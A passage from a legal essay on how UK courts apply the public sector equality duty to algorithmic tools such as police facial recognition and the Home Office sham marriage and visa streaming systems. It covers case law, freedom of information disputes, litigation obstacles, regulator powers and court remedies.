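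Dyson also explained that the regard that is "due" depends on how important the affected part of people's lives is and how unequal their position is, weighed against whatever else the decision-maker properly has to consider.

In *Hurley and Moore* (2012), two teenage students challenged the government's decision to let English universities charge up to £9,000 a year. Their barrister argued that the court should decide for itself whether the minister had given equality enough weight. Lord Justice Elias refused, because this would allow unelected judges to review the merits of almost every public decision. The court had to make sure that the minister had focused properly and conscientiously on the statutory aims and had been clear about the equality implications, but it could not intervene merely because it would have given them more weight.

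The students still won in part on the equality duty. The government had thought carefully about whether higher fees would put off poorer applicants, but the judges found that the minister had not given the package as a whole the rigorous attention the duty required. They declared a breach but left the fees in place.

In *Hotak* (2015), a group of homelessness appeals, the Supreme Court approved Elias's approach. Sifatullah Hotak, who had learning disabilities, relied on his brother for help with daily life. Southwark council decided that with this help he was not "vulnerable", so it did not have to give him priority for housing, and he lost his appeal. Lord Neuberger said that an official reviewing such a case must focus very sharply on whether the applicant has a disability, how serious it is, and how it would affect him if he became homeless. He also said that a conscientious official who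 had never heard of the equality duty could often comply with it.

That last remark is in tension with the first principle in *Brown*, that decision-makers must know about the duty. The two are easier to reconcile when the decision is about a disabled person's needs, because an official who does that job well will consider disability anyway. Ignorance of the duty is much more dangerous when someone is buying software for a police force, because they can do the ordinary job well, comparing price, speed and reliability, without ever considering race.

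Judges also limit how closely they examine an authority's reasoning. When the London borough of Brent closed half its libraries in 2011, residents complained that it had not looked carefully enough at the effect on Asian users. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in *Bailey*. Lord Justice Davis said that councils could not be expected to explore such matters endlessly, or to analyse them as a senior barrister might in court.

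Suppose a police force tests its software on equal numbers of Black and white volunteers, and finds a false positive identification rate of 0.1% for white people and 0.3% for Black people. If officials tell the chief constable only that the average is 0.2%, he does not know the fact that matters most for equality, and a court could find a breach. If they give him both rates and he decides that catching more suspects justifies the gap, a court would not overturn his decision under section 149 unless it was irrational.

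### Choosing how to measure a gap

The distinction between information and weight is less clear when the information is statistical. Essex Police subtracted one group's error rate from another's rather than dividing them, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) called software equitable despite a racial gap when errors were rare enough. Both were decisions about what kind of inequality matters, although they may look like arithmetic.

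*Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), by the Oxford law professor Rebecca Williams, named the choice of metrics among the problems that automated decisions create for judges. Williams thought administrative law could help here, but would have to become more nuanced. *Bridges* offers little guidance because South Wales Police had no measurements to dispute. The most natural extension of *Hurley and Moore* would leave the choice of measure to the authority, as long as its decision-makers knew there was a choice and what the other measure would have shown. A chief constable who had read only the word "equitable" would not meet that condition.

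### The stop near London Bridge

Panopticon's *AI and Policing* points out that the courts did not return to the use of AI in public decisions until more than five years after *Bridges*. The next case came from London, where the Metropolitan Police had used live facial recognition since 2016.

On 23 February 2024, facial recognition cameras near London Bridge station flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black man who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people in areas affected by youth violence. The software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned him anyway, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. They ended the stop after checking his brother's police record and seeing a passport photograph on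 Thompson's phone. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties campaign group that supported his claim, adds in *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos.

Brothers often look alike, so this mistake is weak evidence of racial bias in the software. It is better evidence about the human check that police forces rely on, because the officers suspected an error and still made an innocent man prove who he was.

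Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. Carlo had stayed away from protests and the Notting Hill Carnival to avoid the cameras. The force asked for a pause while it reviewed its policy, and published a new one on 11 September 2024. That December it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The claimants withdrew their challenge to the old policy and went on to challenge the new one.

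### What the claimants argued

Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), heard *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* in January 2026 and dismissed the claim on 21 April. The claimants relied only on human rights. They argued that the policy interfered with private life under Article 8 of the European Convention without being "in accordance with the law", and restricted free expression and assembly under Articles 10 and 11 without being "prescribed by law". Everyone agreed that both arguments depended on whether the policy left officers so much discretion that they could act arbitrarily.

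The claimants accepted that the force had the power to use the technology. They also did not argue that its use was disproportionate, so the judges never considered whether the benefits justified scanning so many people. A statistician at the EHRC, which intervened in the case, counted 1.7 million people scanned in 130 deployments over eight months.

The policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in operations to protect events or infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Most of the argument concerned crime hotspots. To find them, the force lays a grid of hexagons over a map of London, each 400 metres from corner to corner, and scores each hexagon by the number, seriousness and frequency of crimes there. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter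 for its police command area. The policy also sets out which categories of people officers may put on a watchlist.

The claimants objected that officers could also rely on "operational experience" to identify a hotspot. The judges thought this meant the force's collective knowledge of London, not one officer's hunch. They considered the London policy "a long way from *Bridges*", in which South Wales Police could not point to any criteria for where it used its cameras.

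### Why the judges excluded the expert reports

The claimants had commissioned Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to work out how much of the city the policy opened to the cameras. His first estimate was 85%. When the force objected that he had counted back gardens and the Thames, he recalculated using only roads and paths, and got 62%. The force's analysts put the area covered by usable parts of hotspots at 7.6%.

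Holgate and Farbey refused to admit his reports. Courts allow expert evidence only when they reasonably need it to resolve the case, and in judicial review they resolve only points of public law. The judges saw no inherent link between how much of London a policy covers and whether it is lawful. They also excluded one of the force's witness statements and two of Carlo's, largely because she was giving opinions and arguing a case. They described the exchanges between the two sides as a game of ping pong.

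Anil Jain's evidence in *Bridges* had fared much better, because it helped to show why the force should have looked into bias. Utley's reports did not support the claimants' argument in the same way. In an equality duty case, an expert helps most by identifying a question the authority should have asked, and much less by showing that it reached the wrong answer.

If the claim had included an equality duty ground, a different expert report on the same map might have been useful. The expert could have compared the hexagons with census data to calculate how many Black, Asian and white Londoners lived in or near a hotspot. A large difference would have raised the question of whether the force had noticed it.

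### Discrimination "faintly asserted"

Thompson told the court he was worried that the cameras often went to places with larger Black communities. His barrister, Dan Squires, who had also represented Bridges, argued that arbitrary decisions about location might have that result. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the test of legality, but said that Squires had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk. They called the submissions thin and could not find against the policy on that basis.

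They also recorded that the claimants raised no issue under section 149, although the force had produced an equality impact assessment and the policy requires an equality assessment with each application to use the cameras. One likely reason the claimants left the duty out is that the force, unlike South Wales Police, had already commissioned an independent test of its software for bias.

The judges did not examine that test or see the text of NPL's report. They relied on a description by Lindsey Chiswick, the senior official responsible for the technology, who said NPL had found no statistically significant differences by gender or race. Her description, which nobody disputed, is accurate for a threshold of 0.6 but leaves out the racial gap that NPL found at lower thresholds. The omission may not matter much in London, where the force has apparently never gone below 0.6 and has used 0.64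 since July 2024. It would matter a good deal if a force cited the judgment as proof that the software was fair at any threshold.

The court's figures for live use also lack a breakdown by race. The force reported 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person concerned.

In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) calls the absence of a proper equality argument a "missed opportunity". The policy says authorising officers should consider whether a deployment is likely to affect protected groups, but Page doubts that this would prevent racially discriminatory choices of location. He is right that location was the best target for such an argument. The force defined a hotspot as the top quarter of hexagons, and the judges remarked that nobody had challenged this choice. Under section 149, a court could have asked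 whether the force had found out how its definition affected the ethnic mix of the people it scanned, though the court would still not have decided whether the top tenth would be better.

### Why *Bridges* is unaffected

The judgment leaves the equality part of *Bridges* intact but does not apply it. The High Court cannot overrule the Court of Appeal, and it distinguished *Bridges* only on the rules about watchlists and locations. It had no reason to consider what a police force must find out about bias, because neither side asked it to. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* notes that the Court of Appeal looked broadly at questions such as racial bias, while the High Court kept strictly to the terms of one policy.

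The EHRC urged the judges to treat the technology as more intrusive than it had been in 2020, but they found that nothing material had changed significantly. That finding may even help future claimants, because a police force would find it harder to argue that the equality reasoning in *Bridges* applies only to older equipment.

Thompson said after the judgment that he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. According to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo wants the cameras used only in the most serious cases. A court could rule that the policy is too vague, but Holgate and Farbey were clear that judges will not rewrite it, so even a successful appeal might not impose that limit. An appeal would probably not address the equality duty either, because the Court of Appeal is generally reluctant to hear points that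 nobody argued in the lower court.

### Whether the duty rewards paperwork

Suppose two police forces use the same software, which wrongly flags Black passers-by three times as often as white ones. The first force never tests it. The second tests it, records the difference, writes a page explaining why catching suspects matters more, and keeps using it. Only the first has breached section 149, though the software affects passers-by in the same way in both places.

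Sandra Fredman, an Oxford equality lawyer, made this criticism more generally in the *Industrial Law Journal* in 2011, arguing that a duty to have due regard lets a public body think about equality and then do nothing to advance it. She preferred a duty to take steps. The history of the Independent Living Fund supports her, since disabled claimants won in court and a second, better-briefed minister then closed the fund. University fees stayed at £9,000 after *Hurley and Moore*. The Home Office recorded in an equality assessment that its tool for spotting sham marriages flagged some nationalities more often than others, but still used it.

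In *Too Hot, Too Cold or Just Right?* (2013), the barrister and academic Tom Hickman considered how strictly judges should enforce the duty. There is a real risk that they will be too strict. Many claims in those years were really about spending cuts, and the residents of Brent wanted their libraries back more than a better equality assessment. Overly strict courts would encourage authorities to spend money on documents to defend themselves against legal challenges, which would not help the people Fredman is concerned about either.

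The best reply to Fredman begins with the fact that the second force can act on what it now knows. Its officers can raise the threshold, retest, or buy a different system, whereas the first force has no reason to do any of these. A year after *Bridges*, the Metropolitan Police obtained funding for NPL's study, which warned police about using lower thresholds. The judgment may not have been the only reason for the study, but South Wales Police had not commissioned any such test in the three years before the appeal.

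Learning of a disparity also exposes the force to a different kind of claim. A Black man whom officers stopped after a false alert could allege indirect discrimination and use the force's own figures to show the disadvantage. The force would then have to justify its threshold, and the judge would decide whether it was a proportionate way of catching suspects. The judge could consider whether a slightly higher threshold would have caught nearly as many, which *Hurley and Moore* does not allow under section 149. An authority therefore risks breaching the equality duty if it stays ignorant of a disparity, but has to be able to defend any disparity it finds. However, somebody has to bring the discrimination claim, and a person stopped for twenty minutes may not think it worth the trouble.

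Section 149 does not expressly require an authority to give reasons, but one that cannot prove what it considered is likely to lose a legal challenge. Most therefore write something down, which outsiders can then check. Critics could dispute Essex Police's figures for its software only because the force had put them in an assessment. Judges also examine what the documents say. Birmingham and the Isle of Wight had assessments when they restricted adult care, but the assessments were flawed and both councils lost in court.

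A success rate for equality duty claims would be hard to interpret. Among the well-known Court of Appeal cases, claimants won *Bracking*, *Ward* and *Bridges* and lost *Baker*, *Bailey*, *Sheakh* and *RR*. Those cases are famous because they settled points of law, so they are not a fair sample. Counting judgments also misses what happens before a hearing. Thompson's case would count as a defeat, although he received a settlement and the force replaced its policy while the claim was under way. Big Brother Watch points out that the new policy removed broad watchlist categories such as "victims" and "associates" of other people on the list. It credits the lawsuit, but Holgate and Farbey found that the force had decided on a review in March 2024, two months before the claim began.

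Fredman's criticism is most convincing when an authority already knows who will suffer and has decided to accept it. Ministers closing a fund for severely disabled people knew who would lose money without a study, and the alternative was expensive. With software, an authority often cannot see a difference in error rates until someone measures it, and raising the match threshold may remove much of the difference, though the software will then miss some suspects. A duty that only requires an authority to examine the effects of a decision is therefore likely to change more decisions about software than about budgets. It will do less where the gap persists at every usable setting, or where the police force regards a higher rate of recognising Black suspects as a benefit.

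## How a challenge reaches court

Judges look at how an authority treated equality only if somebody brings a claim and a court lets it proceed. Edward Bridges could see the police van with the cameras on it, but most people never see the software that a public body uses on them. A potential claimant therefore has to discover the software and learn enough to make an arguable case quickly.

### Finding out that a tool exists

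When the Home Office decides to investigate whether an engaged couple's relationship is genuine, it writes to them but does not tell them that software picked them out. According to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*, people affected by automated decisions usually see only the end of the process, such as a letter stopping a benefit, and do not know that automation played a part.

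Discovery therefore falls mostly to charities, journalists and academics, who rely on the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds and complain to the Information Commissioner if it refuses, but the requester must know roughly what to ask for. Public Law Project, a legal charity, described departments' willingness to engage with its requests as "patchy" in its *Written evidence (NTL0046)* to a parliamentary committee in 2021.

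Morgan Currie and Alli Spring studied requests to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about automated welfare systems and collected 44 internal documents that the department had released. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, requesters who complained to the Commissioner saw more than those who accepted the department's standard refusals.

### Three years of requests about sham marriages

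Registrars must refer a couple to the Home Office if one of them lacks secure immigration status and has no exemption. Since April 2019, software has sorted referrals from England and Wales into green and red. A green couple can marry after the usual 28 days' notice. The Home Office can extend a red couple's notice to 70 days and call them for interviews, and they cannot marry on that notice if they do not cooperate. The tool is a random forest classifier, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from past cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* reports that the Home Office trained it on three years of earlier referrals.

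On 27 November 2020 the Public Law Project asked for any EIA of the tool, and received one within three weeks. The Home Office had blacked out the eight criteria the tool used, but left in a graph of how often couples of each nationality got a red light. Bulgarians, Greeks, Romanians and Albanians had the highest rates, between 20% and 25%.

So the EIA itself was easy to get. Departments sometimes withhold these documents, but they may struggle to defend doing so. Markson (2023) reports in *ICO 'naively accepted disingenuous' Home Office arguments in FoI decision, tribunal rules* that a tribunal called the public interest in withholding an EIA on stop and search "negligible".

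The eight criteria were much harder to get. The Home Office took until June 2021 to complete an internal review, and in July 2022 the Commissioner agreed that the department could keep them secret. The charity appealed to the First-tier Tribunal. It had not asked how much weight the tool gave each criterion, and it argued that without the weights nobody could be confident of beating the system. It also argued that the Home Office had already released a few criteria without suggesting that this did any harm. In *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the tribunal dismissed the appeal, finding that people who knew the criteria would predictably adapt their behaviour or their answers to avoid detection.

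The panel accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but thought the criteria would not help anyone understand it, because referral into the tool could have the same effect. That is only partly convincing. The graph showed what happened to couples after referral, so the number of Albanians whom registrars referred does not by itself explain why so many failed. However, the tool also uses registrars' reports of suspicious behaviour, so if registrars are quicker to suspect some nationalities, their suspicion will affect its results.

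The charity had also asked for the figures behind the graph, which was not fully labelled. The panel thought the Home Office might well hold them, but ruled that a request for "copies" of an EIA did not cover underlying data. A request should therefore cover the data, drafts and analysis behind the assessment as well as the assessment itself.

The charity appealed again, but in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), Judge Zachary Citron of the Upper Tribunal found no legal error. Two professors had given evidence that people often cannot "game" an automated system, but he thought they had paid too little attention to applicants who simply lie and to criminal gangs. The panel did not need proof that anyone had cheated the tool before. More than three years after its first request, the charity knew three of the eight criteria.

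The panel had suggested judicial review as another way to deal with the discrimination, and remarked that the charity had been able to show the discrimination without the criteria. A claimant could quote that remark but could not rely on it for much, because the Home Office was not a party to the case and the panel never considered whether the department could justify the difference between nationalities.

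### Who may sue, and how soon

To bring a judicial review, a claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, known as standing. Judges have often accepted that organisations with real expertise in the subject have it. This matters for software because the people affected may not know about it, and each may have suffered little. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, could therefore challenge a tool for sorting visa applications although it was not a visa applicant.

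The rules on standing still limit who can bring a challenge. In 2022 the High Court considered a challenge to how ministers had filled senior posts during the pandemic. It held that the Runnymede Trust, which works on race equality, had standing to argue that the Health Secretary had breached the equality duty, and the trust won a declaration. The Good Law Project, which campaigns on a much wider range of issues, did not have standing. A specialist charity suing alongside someone the software has affected would be more likely to have standing than a general campaign group.

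The time limit is a bigger obstacle. A claimant must file promptly, and at the latest within three months after the grounds for the claim first arose. The limit applies even if the claimant does not know about the decision, although a judge can extend it for a good reason. The sham marriage tool had been running for 19 months when the Public Law Project sent its first request, so a challenge to the decision to introduce it would already have been more than a year late.

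Claimants try to avoid this by challenging a recent decision or the authority's continuing use of the system. Bridges filed his claim more than six months after the second deployment he complained about, and the Court of Appeal's declaration covered the force's ongoing failure as well as the two deployments. A couple who have just received an investigation letter also have a recent decision to challenge. The Court of Appeal rejected a freestanding duty to monitor in *RR v Enfield*, so it is sensible for claimants to identify exactly what the authority is doing now that engages section 149.

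### What a letter before claim can reveal

The parties to a judicial review don't normally have to give each other their relevant documents, as they would in ordinary civil litigation. Instead, the authority owes the court a duty of candour, so it must explain its decision fully and frankly, including facts that harm its case. A judge can order it to produce particular documents if the case cannot be decided fairly without them. But the claimant must first show an arguable case to get permission, and in challenges involving software, the authority often holds the facts needed to do that.

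A potential claimant can learn something earlier by sending a letter before claim, which sets out the legal complaint and invites a reply, normally within 14 days. The Public Law Project sent one to the Home Office on 16 February 2023, two weeks after it lost in the First-tier Tribunal. It argued that:

- the tool appeared to discriminate indirectly on grounds of nationality, which the Act treats as part of race;
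- the Home Office did not appear to have met the equality duty;
- its secrecy broke data protection rules on transparency;
- if officials did not review every red case, the software was making a decision that the law entrusts to the Home Secretary.

The correspondence soon superseded some of the charity's research. The tool now used six criteria instead of eight, and the Home Office said that since at least the end of 2021 officials had reviewed every red case before deciding whether to investigate, although the EIA had suggested otherwise. If the Home Office's account was right, the charity's complaint about human review was already out of date when the charity made it. Legal Action Group concludes that evidence about automated tools goes out of date quickly, because it may be accurate only until the next software update.

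No judgment on the tool's lawfulness seems to have followed. The Home Office still uses the tool, but has changed its public guidance slightly. Under the December 2021 guidance, it would extend a couple's notice period after a "fail". Under the November 2025 version (Home Office, 2025), it "may" do so after "additional scrutiny from a decision maker". The new wording matches what officials said they were already doing, but does not explain why some nationalities fail more often, which was the equality complaint.

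The tribunals refused to release the criteria, but a judge in a judicial review might still have ordered their disclosure. Information released under the 2000 Act is available to everyone, including people arranging sham marriages, whereas a judge can restrict sensitive documents to the parties' lawyers and experts. A claimant who gets permission may therefore see material that no freedom of information request would produce.

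### Proving that a group does worse

A claim for indirect discrimination, unlike one under the equality duty, requires proof that the tool puts a group at a disadvantage. The Home Office's graph is better evidence than most claimants have, because it came from the authority and covered the tool in dispute.

openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks* gives official figures for 2016 to 2022. Registry offices referred 107,432 cases, and the Home Office extended about 15,000 of them (14%) for investigation. The Home Office found 1,319 marriages to be shams, about 9% of the number it investigated. The rates of 20% to 25% for four nationalities are well above 14%, though the comparison is rough because officials sorted cases manually until 2019.

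The Home Office could reply that sham marriages are more common among some nationalities, and that the tool has correctly learned this. To test this, a claimant would need the outcomes of investigations by nationality. Suppose registrars refer 1,000 couples from country A and 1,000 from country B. The tool flags 250 couples from A and 100 from B, and investigators find that a tenth of the flagged marriages in each group are shams. The Home Office could say that a flag is equally reliable for both groups. But if the tool missed no shams, it flagged 225 of the 975 genuine couples from A (23%) and 90 of the 990 genuine couples from B (9%). A genuine couple from A would be about two and a half times as likely to face an investigation.

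Even those figures would depend on whether the investigators were impartial. The tool learned from past outcomes, and Chai Patel of the Joint Council told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that past enforcement was biased against some nationalities. The Home Office denied that the tool was indirectly biased.

The Home Office has also denied that the algorithm uses nationality as a factor, according to EIN's *Public Law Project begins judicial review over ‘discriminatory’ Home Office algorithm*. If that is right, the claimants could not easily allege direct discrimination and would need to rely on the statistics. The visa case was simpler because the Home Office admitted using nationality.

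### How the visa streaming tool was withdrawn

The Home Office's "streaming tool" gave each visa application a red, amber or green rating. Officials spent longer on red applications and had to justify any approval of one to a more senior colleague. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and applicants who held one automatically got a red rating.

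The Joint Council challenged the tool with help from Foxglove, a non-profit that focuses on the fair use of technology. They had no access to the full workings of the algorithm, but the Home Office had confirmed in a letter that nationality was one of the factors, which they argued was direct discrimination. The letter meant the claimants could show that the tool treated people differently because of nationality without needing the weights, the error rates or an expert analysis.

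The Home Office answered that ministers had used their power under the Equality Act to authorise officials to examine some nationalities' applications more rigorously. The claimants replied that the authorisation covered only extra scrutiny, but the ratings were influencing the result. An official who sees a red rating may look harder for reasons to refuse. The borders inspectorate had reported in 2017 that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". The difference between the success rates is weaker evidence, because applicants rated red would be refused more often even if the tool identified doubtful applications fairly.

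The claimants also argued that the tool was irrational because its predictions were partly self-fulfilling. The Home Office counted a visa refusal as an "adverse event", and a nationality with many adverse events could go on the suspect list. Applicants of that nationality then got red ratings, officials refused more of them, and the refusals helped keep the nationality on the list. A court could accept this argument without deciding how many of the refusals were wrong.

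On 3 August 2020, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"* notes that the claimants had asked for an order stopping its use until the Home Office had reviewed it, so they got in substance what they had requested. The Home Office also promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection impact assessments of any new system, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020).

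The barristers' chambers describes this as the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. It created no precedent, however, because no judge decided whether the tool was unlawful. The next claimant with a similar complaint has to argue the whole case from the beginning. The Home Office also avoided the risk of a ruling that would have applied to its other tools.

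The redesigned system seems to have been better. David Neal, then chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that it was mostly working well, according to EIN, and the Home Office thanked his inspectors for noting the high quality of its EIAs.

### Who pays

The losing side in a judicial review usually pays the winner's costs as well as its own. Legal aid is available to some people on low incomes, but charities generally have to find the money themselves. A judge can cap a claimant's liability in a public interest case, but only after giving permission, so the claimant has no protection before then. In Bridges, both sides agreed not to seek costs. In the visa case, donors supported the claim, according to Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020).

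A challenge involving software costs more because someone has to work through technical documents, and an expert may have to explain them. The judge may not admit the expert's report, as Shaun Thompson's lawyers discovered.

A breach of the equality duty does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. A couple who proved that the Home Office had never investigated why the tool failed so many Romanians might win a declaration, but no compensation for the delay to their wedding. For that, they would have to prove a wrong against them, such as discrimination. They could bring a discrimination claim in the county court, normally within six months, and seek damages that include injury to feelings. They would also have to show that the tool caused their treatment, which is difficult if nobody told them about it. A charity can argue the equality duty claim for everyone the tool affects, but would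 receive no damages to help fund its next case.

### What the equality regulator can do

The Equality and Human Rights Commission does not face most of these obstacles. Under the Equality Act 2006, it can formally assess whether an authority has complied with the equality duty, and require it to hand over documents and evidence. The Commission does not have to find an affected person, and the three-month limit does not apply to an assessment. If it finds that the authority has failed, it can issue a compliance notice, which requires the authority to comply and to explain in writing within 28 days what it has done or will do. If the authority does not, the Commission can ask the High Court to order compliance. The Commission can also bring its own judicial review, intervene in someone else's, and help individuals pay for discrimination claims.

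The Equality and Human Rights Commission has used its assessment power against the Home Office, though to examine policy rather than software. In November 2020, the month of the Public Law Project's first request, it published an assessment of the "hostile environment" immigration measures and found that the department had not complied with the equality duty. The Home Office then agreed to an action plan.

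The Commission has mostly used other powers on algorithms. In 2022 it issued guidance on AI and the equality duty and announced that it would look at how about 30 local authorities were using AI. It helped to fund a claim by Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier who lost access to the app after its facial checks failed to recognise him. He settled in 2024. The equality duty did not apply because the claim was against a private company. The Commission also intervened in Thompson's case on human rights grounds. It does not appear to have carried out a formal assessment of a public body's algorithm or issued a compliance notice about one.

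The sham marriage tool would be a good candidate for the Commission to examine. The Commission could demand the criteria, the figures behind the graph and the outcomes for each nationality, and review them without telling the public how to cheat. But it is a small regulator responsible for all of equality law, and a court claim by a charity costs the Commission nothing.

### Whether official records make tools easier to find

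In November 2021 the government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies explain what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it. They are meant to publish the completed records on a central website, but for years hardly any did. Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent* counted seven official records, while the charity's own register listed 55 tools. Neither the Home Office nor the DWP had published any records.

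The standard is now mandatory for central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. By spring 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The article also reports that departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial collection, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

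A charity researching central government can therefore find many tools without sending a request. For example, the Home Office has published a record for the system that replaced the streaming tool. The standard's wide scope helps, because a register limited to AI could have left out both tools. In Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024), a Home Office minister says that neither used AI, but the claimants' complaint about the streaming tool did not depend on whether it did.

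The register is much less useful for policing. Departments have to publish, but police forces and local councils do not. The government's *Algorithmic transparency records* site lists West Midlands Police and has a joint entry for Hampshire and Thames Valley, but does not list the South Wales, Essex or Metropolitan forces.

A department also has to identify its own tools, and outsiders may not know what is missing. The DWP refused to release a list of AI tools it planned to put on the register because it intended to publish the information later. In September 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025) ruled that the department could not refuse on that ground and gave it 30 days to disclose the parts of the list it had not already published. Even after the increase in records, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) describes the Home Office's immigration tools as operating in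 "near-total secrecy" and calls for a robust public register. The report, written for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, also covers the sham marriage tool. "Near-total" is an overstatement because the Home Office publishes some records, but a record need not include what a claimant most needs, such as the failure rate for each nationality.

A record could also affect the time limit. Departments publish one when a tool is in public pilot or live use, after they have decided to buy or build it. Someone who learns of a tool from its record could ask a judge for more time because the department had kept it quiet until then. Delay after publication is harder to excuse, because the department can answer that anyone interested could have looked the tool up, so publishing a record may leave a claimant with less time to act.

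## What courts order and what public bodies do next

A claimant who has found the software, filed in time and proved a breach still depends on the judge for a remedy. Remedies in judicial review are discretionary, so a judge can rule that an authority broke the law and order nothing. The available orders differ a good deal in what they compel:

| Order | What the authority has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
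| Declaration | Nothing specific | *Bridges* (2020) |
| Quashing order | Stop relying on the decision, and take it again lawfully if it still wants to | The first closure of the Independent Living Fund (2013) |
| Suspended quashing order | The same, but from a later date | Available since 2022 |
| Mandatory order | Carry out the steps the judge specifies | *DXK* (2024) |

An authority can be in contempt of court for disobeying a mandatory order, but not for failing to act on a declaration, because a declaration contains no instruction.

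### What the *Bridges* declaration required

By the end of the appeal, Bridges and South Wales Police agreed that he needed only a declaration, but disagreed on its wording. The Court of Appeal adopted the force's draft, which it thought reflected the judgment more accurately.

The Court of Appeal's sealed order in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) contains three declarations, one for each ground Bridges won. The judges did not order the force to test its software or stop using the cameras in the meantime, and they set no deadline.

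The equality declaration also omits the reason for the breach. It records that the force did not comply with section 149, but not that the force had failed to check for bias. The words "on an ongoing basis" are the most useful to a future claimant, because they meant the force could not carry on as before without remaining in breach. Anyone who wanted to make the force comply would still have had to go back to court.

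Declarations work because public bodies usually respect them. *R (Coulthard) v Secretary of State for the Environment* (2025) was a Court of Appeal case about dangerous dogs. In it, Lord Justice Singh, who had also sat in *Bridges*, took it for granted that a minister would comply with a declaration, as constitutional convention requires.

### Why *DXK* ended in a mandatory order

The Home Office's record on asylum housing is a good reason not to rely on convention alone. In the *DMA* case of December 2020, the High Court declared that the department was acting unlawfully by not monitoring how it housed disabled people. Amunwa (2024), in *Failure to monitor accommodation delays for pregnant asylum seekers found unlawful*, reports that the court then paused DXK's claim while the department worked on its system, and cancelled a trial in July 2022 because the department agreed to monitor pregnant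 women and new mothers as well. When the trial took place in December 2023, the department was monitoring neither group. The judge, Paul Bowen KC, found that it had not honoured its undertakings and had offered no evidence to explain why.

According to DXK's barristers in No5 Barristers' Chambers' *R (DXK) v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024), this inaction counted in favour of a mandatory order. The High Court's *DXK -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department (anonymity order)* (2024) requires the department to collect and monitor the three figures it had admitted it lacked: the number of pregnant women and new mothers who need accommodation, the average delay before it instructs a contractor to house them, and the average delay afterwards. The department must also work out how many of these women, and what proportion, move to longer-term housing before the "protected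 period" around the birth, and how long they spend on average in initial accommodation before moving.

Bowen also refused the department permission to appeal on this point and ordered it to pay 60% of DXK's costs from July 2022.

The order is much more precise than the *Bridges* declaration, but all five figures concern pregnant women and new mothers, so the department would need separate figures for other asylum seekers to see whether these women wait longer. The order also sets no target, so the department would comply even if waits grew, as long as it counted accurately. That is consistent with a duty about process, but it may disappoint the women in the hotels.

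Amunwa notes that the judge set no timetable, requiring the system only as soon as reasonably practicable, and kept no way to supervise progress. Eighteen months later, an MP asked how many asylum seekers the Home Office had moved in late pregnancy between 2022 and 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025), the minister replied that the department had not recorded this in a reportable format and was still testing a tool that should let it do so. The answer suggests slow progress, but it does not prove a breach, because the MP had not asked for the five figures in the order.

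In January 2026 Bowen dealt with another High Court case about a new mother in a small hotel room, *FXO -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department (anonymity order)* (2026). The Home Office had known of her pregnancy since at least August. It had agreed to move her and pay her costs, but he made an interim order because of "endemic delays in the system". He called it "troubling" that the department was still breaching its own policy on pregnant women after a succession of cases. His criticism concerned the housing, not the data order. Better data would not have found her a flat, but the figures would reveal delays of this kind.

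A court could similarly order a police force to measure, by a fixed date, its software's false positive identification rate for each ethnic group at every threshold the force uses. On the evidence of *DXK*, a judge is most likely to make such an order when an authority has already ignored a ruling.

### Quashing the rules on restraining children

A quashing order removes a decision's legal force, so it takes effect without the authority's cooperation. The Court of Appeal made one in *C (A Minor)*, a 2008 case about secure training centres, where the state detained children aged 12 to 17. The Justice Secretary had laid rules before Parliament that allowed staff to physically restrain children to ensure good order and discipline. He had not carried out a race equality impact assessment, although the old section 71 required one in that case. The lower court found a breach but left the rules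 in place, so the claimant appealed.

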